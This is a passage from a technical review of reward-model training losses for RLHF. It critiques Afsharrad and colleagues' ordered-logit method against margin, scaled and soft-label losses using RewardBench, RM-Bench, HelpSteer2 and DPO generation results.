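Afsharrad and colleagues leave the plain loss out of their main results, so their tables rank ways of using the grade but don't show whether any of them is better than ignoring it. This omission matters because, in the 70-billion-parameter comparison, the margin loss performed only as well as the plain loss when training from scratch.

They trained all their models with a single random seed. Their hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the batch size, a separate learning rate for the thresholds, how often the thresholds were updated, and the strength λ of the penalty on them. They report no search over margins, weights or soft labels, although they criticise the need for developers to tune those numbers. The best λ varied by model and dataset, so the ordered logit was tuned for each experiment, while the losses with hand-set numbers apparently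 kept the same values throughout.

They also trained for eight epochs, compared with one for Wang and colleagues, and chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. That choice avoids some of the overfitting from long training, but long training may still put the scaled loss at a disadvantage, because its weights lose their effect as a network fits its data.

Afsharrad and colleagues also don't describe how the hand-set losses treat pairs graded zero, which make up about a fifth of HelpSteer2. The ordered logit treats them as ties. Among the hand-set losses, a weight of zero would drop them, a soft label of 0.5 would pull the gap towards zero, and a margin of zero would train the model to prefer an arbitrary response. How these pairs are treated could easily matter as much as the choice of loss.

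On RM-Bench, the scores for maths and code mostly lie between 48% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The models learned little about either subject with any of the losses, so differences in the total score come mainly from chat and safety. Safety scores vary most, from 62% to 91% for the models trained on HelpSteer2, even though that dataset contains no unsafe prompts or responses. How a model trained on harmless prompts scores responses to harmful ones may depend on chance in training. For example, when Mistral is trained on HelpSteer2, the symmetric ordered logit scores 14 points higher than the free version on safety in RM-Bench but 11 points lower on safety in RewardBench.

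### How much of this is chance?

An experiment with label noise gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Afsharrad and colleagues retrained the symmetric ordered logit on HelpSteer2 with Llama after moving 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels up or down by one grade. On RewardBench, these models scored 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels, so the model whose labels had all been altered did best. RM-Bench scores ranged from 64.7 to 67.3. Afsharrad and colleagues say that differences of this size from the clean result aren't meaningful.

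By that standard, a gap of up to 3.8 points on RewardBench or 2.6 on RM-Bench could be noise. In the seven rows where the symmetric ordered logit comes first, it leads the best hand-set loss by 4.1, 3.4 and 0.2 points on RewardBench and by 1.7, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 on RM-Bench. Only the 4.1-point lead is too large to fall within that range. The number of wins is still some evidence for the method, because chance would rarely give one of six equally good methods so many first places. But the wins could come from better tuning rather than a better loss.

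The noise in this experiment moves labels up or down with equal probability and never reverses a preference. If an annotator calls the freezer answer about stale bread "slightly better", the altered label is either "better" or a tie. A model trained on these labels still learns from almost all the original winners, so unsurprisingly it ranks responses about as well. Afsharrad and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of robustness and say that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias, but this noise isn't systematic. If anything, the result suggests that the exact grade contributes little to RewardBench accuracy.

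Replacing labels with random ones does more damage. RewardBench scores fall to 80.4 with 25% random labels, 75.7 with 50% and 72.2 with 75%. A random label reverses the preference three times in seven, so these levels reverse about 11%, 21% and 32% of the preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't repeat the test with other losses, so it can't show that the ordered logit is more robust.

Judging by the same numbers, the hand-set losses were probably poorly tuned or unlucky with Llama on HelpSteer2. With clean labels, the margin, scaled and soft-label losses scored 80.2, 75.7 and 72.2. Switching from the ordered logit to the scaled loss lowered the score as much as randomising half the labels, and switching to soft labels lowered it as much as randomising three quarters. It is hard to believe that the losses themselves do this much harm, especially since the scaled loss beats the ordered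 logit with Mistral on the same dataset, and soft labels beat it with Zephyr.

### Predicting the grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts the annotator's grade. For the hand-set losses, they fitted the thresholds after training, with the reward model frozen.

The table gives their results on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. The last row, which isn't from the paper, estimates how well someone would do by calling every pair a tie. This estimate is based on the mix of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset (22% zero and 33% slight, with a standard deviation of 1.72).

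| Method | Average error, in grades | Exactly right | Within one grade | Within two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Calling every pair a tie | about 1.4 | 22% | 55% | 83% |

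The ordered logit does much better than the other methods, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds afterwards can't recover what joint training learns. But all three hand-set losses do worse on every measure than calling every pair a tie. Their reward models rank most pairs correctly, so the reward gaps must contain some information about the grade that the fitting procedure failed to extract.

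One reason is that the procedure fits thresholds but no scale factor. The ordered logit assumes logistic noise of a fixed size. Joint training adjusts the rewards to suit that noise, but a frozen model's rewards can't change. Suppose its gaps are ten times too large for the noise, and the thresholds for "slightly better" have grown from 0.5 and 1.5 to 5 and 15 to match. At a gap of 8, the formula gives "slightly better" a probability of 95%. If the noise were also ten times larger, the probability would be 24%. If the annotator in fact slightly preferred the other response, the loss on that pair is 13.0 with the fixed noise, compared with 2.1 with the larger noise. A few such pairs can dominate the fit and move the thresholds away from the values that best predict the grades. Dividing Δ − ζ by a fitted number s would correct this but add one parameter.

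Afsharrad and colleagues made the problem worse by fitting the thresholds to gaps on the training pairs, which the frozen models had already seen five times. A network's gaps are larger and more often correct on pairs it has partly memorised than on new ones. With the margin loss, 77.8% of predictions were within one grade on the training pairs, compared with 48.7% on the held-out pairs. The ordered logit also learned its thresholds on the training pairs, and its share fell from 95.7% to 72.5%, but the penalty on its thresholds had kept its rewards small.

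It is fairer to compare the ordered logit's results in the table with those from always guessing a tie. The ordered logit gets 72.5% of pairs within one grade, compared with 55% for guessing a tie, and 30% exactly right, compared with 22%. It has therefore learned something about preference strength, though less than the comparison with the other losses suggests. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise a higher figure of about 85% within one grade, which comes from HelpSteer3 validation data, but they report no results for other methods on that data.

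### The size of the errors

Afsharrad and colleagues do include the plain loss in one experiment, an analysis of wrongly ranked RewardBench pairs. Llama trained on HelpSteer2 misranked 433 pairs with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordered logit. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average and by as much as 20. For the ordered logit, the average was 0.50 and the largest error was about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the drop in the average as an 87% reduction in error severity.

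Comparing the number of errors is meaningful, although it uses only one run of each method. The errors also fit poorly with the main results, because 282 errors in 2,985 pairs is an accuracy of 90.6%, while the same configuration averages 84.3% on RewardBench in the main table. RewardBench weights its categories equally, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

The errors are measured in raw reward units, which the two methods scale differently. The plain loss does not limit how far the rewards spread as training continues, but the penalty in the ordered logit does. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. The scale can be arbitrary. On RewardBench, the rewards from Wang and colleagues' best model run from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 is as likely to be the better one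 of its pair as the worse one.

Errors should therefore be compared with the gaps on correctly ranked pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report those gaps for this experiment. In their runs on HelpSteer3, though, the ordered logit gave preferred responses rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −2 to −1 on held-out data, so typical gaps were between 1 and 4. An error of 2.5 is large by comparison.

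The raw numbers would matter if a developer read σ(Δ) as a probability, since an error of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong response and an error of 0.50 means 62%. They would also matter in reinforcement learning if the developer used the same penalty strength β for every reward model. Rescaling the rewards would remove both problems if the only thing wrong with the plain model's gaps is that they are too large everywhere.

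### A constant margin as a control

Llama 2's ablation couldn't separate the effect of the information in the grades from the effect of having any margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* includes the missing control, although it uses direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a separate reward model. In DPO, the tuned language model also acts as a reward model. Its reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied that response's probability.

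The experiment tuned Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models. It compared no margin, a margin of 1 for every pair, a margin equal to the difference between the two responses' scores, and a scaled loss weighted by that difference. The ± values are confidence intervals over six seeds.

| Training | RewardBench | Accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs | Rank correlation of gap with score difference |
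|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 75.46 ± 0.21 | 71.15 ± 0.18 | 0.300 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 75.78 ± 0.29 | 71.18 ± 0.28 | 0.298 |
| Graded margin | 77.45 ± 0.25 | 71.85 ± 0.34 | 0.345 |
| Graded weight | 77.13 ± 0.29 | 72.05 ± 0.16 | 0.345 |

On RewardBench, the graded margin adds 2.0 points and the constant margin adds 0.3, which is within the uncertainty, so most of the benefit comes from the grades. The graded weight does about as well as the graded margin on all three measures. The run without a margin is a reasonable control for the scaled loss, because a constant weight would only change the size of the updates.

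The last column reports a rare direct test of whether the reward gap follows preference strength. Grades strengthen the correlation, whether used as a margin or as a weight, while a constant margin leaves it unchanged. But even the better correlations are weak, so the reward gap in these models is still a poor measure of how much better one response is than the other.

The control isn't perfect. If the average score difference is well above 1, the graded margin is larger on average, and its size could explain part of its advantage. UltraFeedback's score differences are also finer and probably more consistent than human annotators' grades.

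A smaller experiment in the same paper, with 5,000 training pairs, did not reproduce this result. RewardBench scores were 73.1 without a margin, 73.5 with a constant margin, 73.8 with graded margins and 73.5 with graded weights, all within about one confidence interval of each other. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, both kinds of margin lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, while graded weights raised it by 1.2. The graded margin therefore showed a clear benefit only with the larger dataset, whereas Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because it became less useful with more data.

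### From ranking to better answers

A higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a better reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports one average that leaves out RewardBench because of known contamination between the benchmark and training data. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8 on RewardBench but averages 57.8 on three other benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has no special training as a judge, scores lower on RewardBench (84.1) but averages higher on the other three (64.5). Leads of one or two points between losses are much smaller than these differences.

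Developers ultimately want a language model that gives better answers. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO versions of the three losses and compared the answers on three automatic tests, all of which used GPT-4 models as judges.

| DPO version | MT Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (standard error) | Arena Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.66) | 52.8 (−2.7, +2.7) |
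| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.67) | 52.6 (−2.7, +2.8) |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.68) | 52.9 (−2.4, +3.1) |

On AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, the differences between losses are far smaller than the reported errors. Wang and colleagues say that the scaled loss performs best, but its only visible lead is 0.08 points on MT Bench. They report no error for that benchmark and also used it to choose checkpoints.

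The source of the preferences mattered more than the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues trained plain DPO on preferences inferred from the helpfulness ratings instead of direct comparisons, the AlpacaEval score fell from 40.4 to 32.6 and the Arena Hard score from 52.8 to 47.7. A developer with a limited budget would gain more from collecting direct comparisons than from choosing between these losses.

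In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, generation results differ by loss. With UltraRM as the judge, the model with graded margins beat the model without margins on 61.3% of prompts, and the model with graded weights beat it on 53.7%, even though the graded models rank existing responses equally well. The model with a constant margin won on 54.9%, although the margin did not improve its ranking. A margin keeps pushing pairs apart after the model has ranked them correctly, so it may change the model's own writing more than a weight does.

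UltraRM isn't a neutral judge, because its developers trained it partly on UltraFeedback, with margins based on the same scores. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample of prompts. After correction for length, the graded margin won 12.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the constant margin and no margin each won 11.7%, and the graded weight won 11.0%, with intervals of 0.7 to 1.0 points. The order is similar, but the differences are too small to be sure of.

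These DPO results don't show how the losses compare when a separate reward model guides reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward gap matters most. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with their scaled model after ExPO and with a regression model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings, but not with a plain or margin-loss model. With the scaled model, PPO reached 58.6 on Arena Hard and REINFORCE reached 85.0, so the result depended heavily on the choice of algorithm, which is unrelated to the loss. The PPO experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* compared reward models with and without a margin, but the margins came from an ensemble's estimates instead of annotators' grades.

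### Weights in a specialised reward model

The role-play experiment in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is closer to ordinary use, since the reward model has to pick a good response from five to ten candidates on each of 500 questions. It compares the plain loss with a loss weighted by 1, 3 or 10, using a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. When trained on 31,000 role-play examples, the plain model gave its highest score to a good response on 48.6% of questions, and the weighted model on 49.3%. When an equal amount of general data without quality labels was added, the figures rose to 51.2% and 53.4%.

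With 500 questions, a result near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so neither gain is clear by itself. Accuracy on pairs of responses rose by 0.6 and 1.5 points, in the same direction as the scaled loss's gains elsewhere. The paper's own method predicts a distribution of ratings for each response. It did better once it also used the quality labels, picking a good response on 50.7% and 55.8% of questions.

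Weights and margins have remained optional additions. The same 2026 paper's survey of earlier work describes the Bradley-Terry loss as still a standard part of reward models that output a single score. It says much of the research on those models has gone into better data and changes to the model itself.
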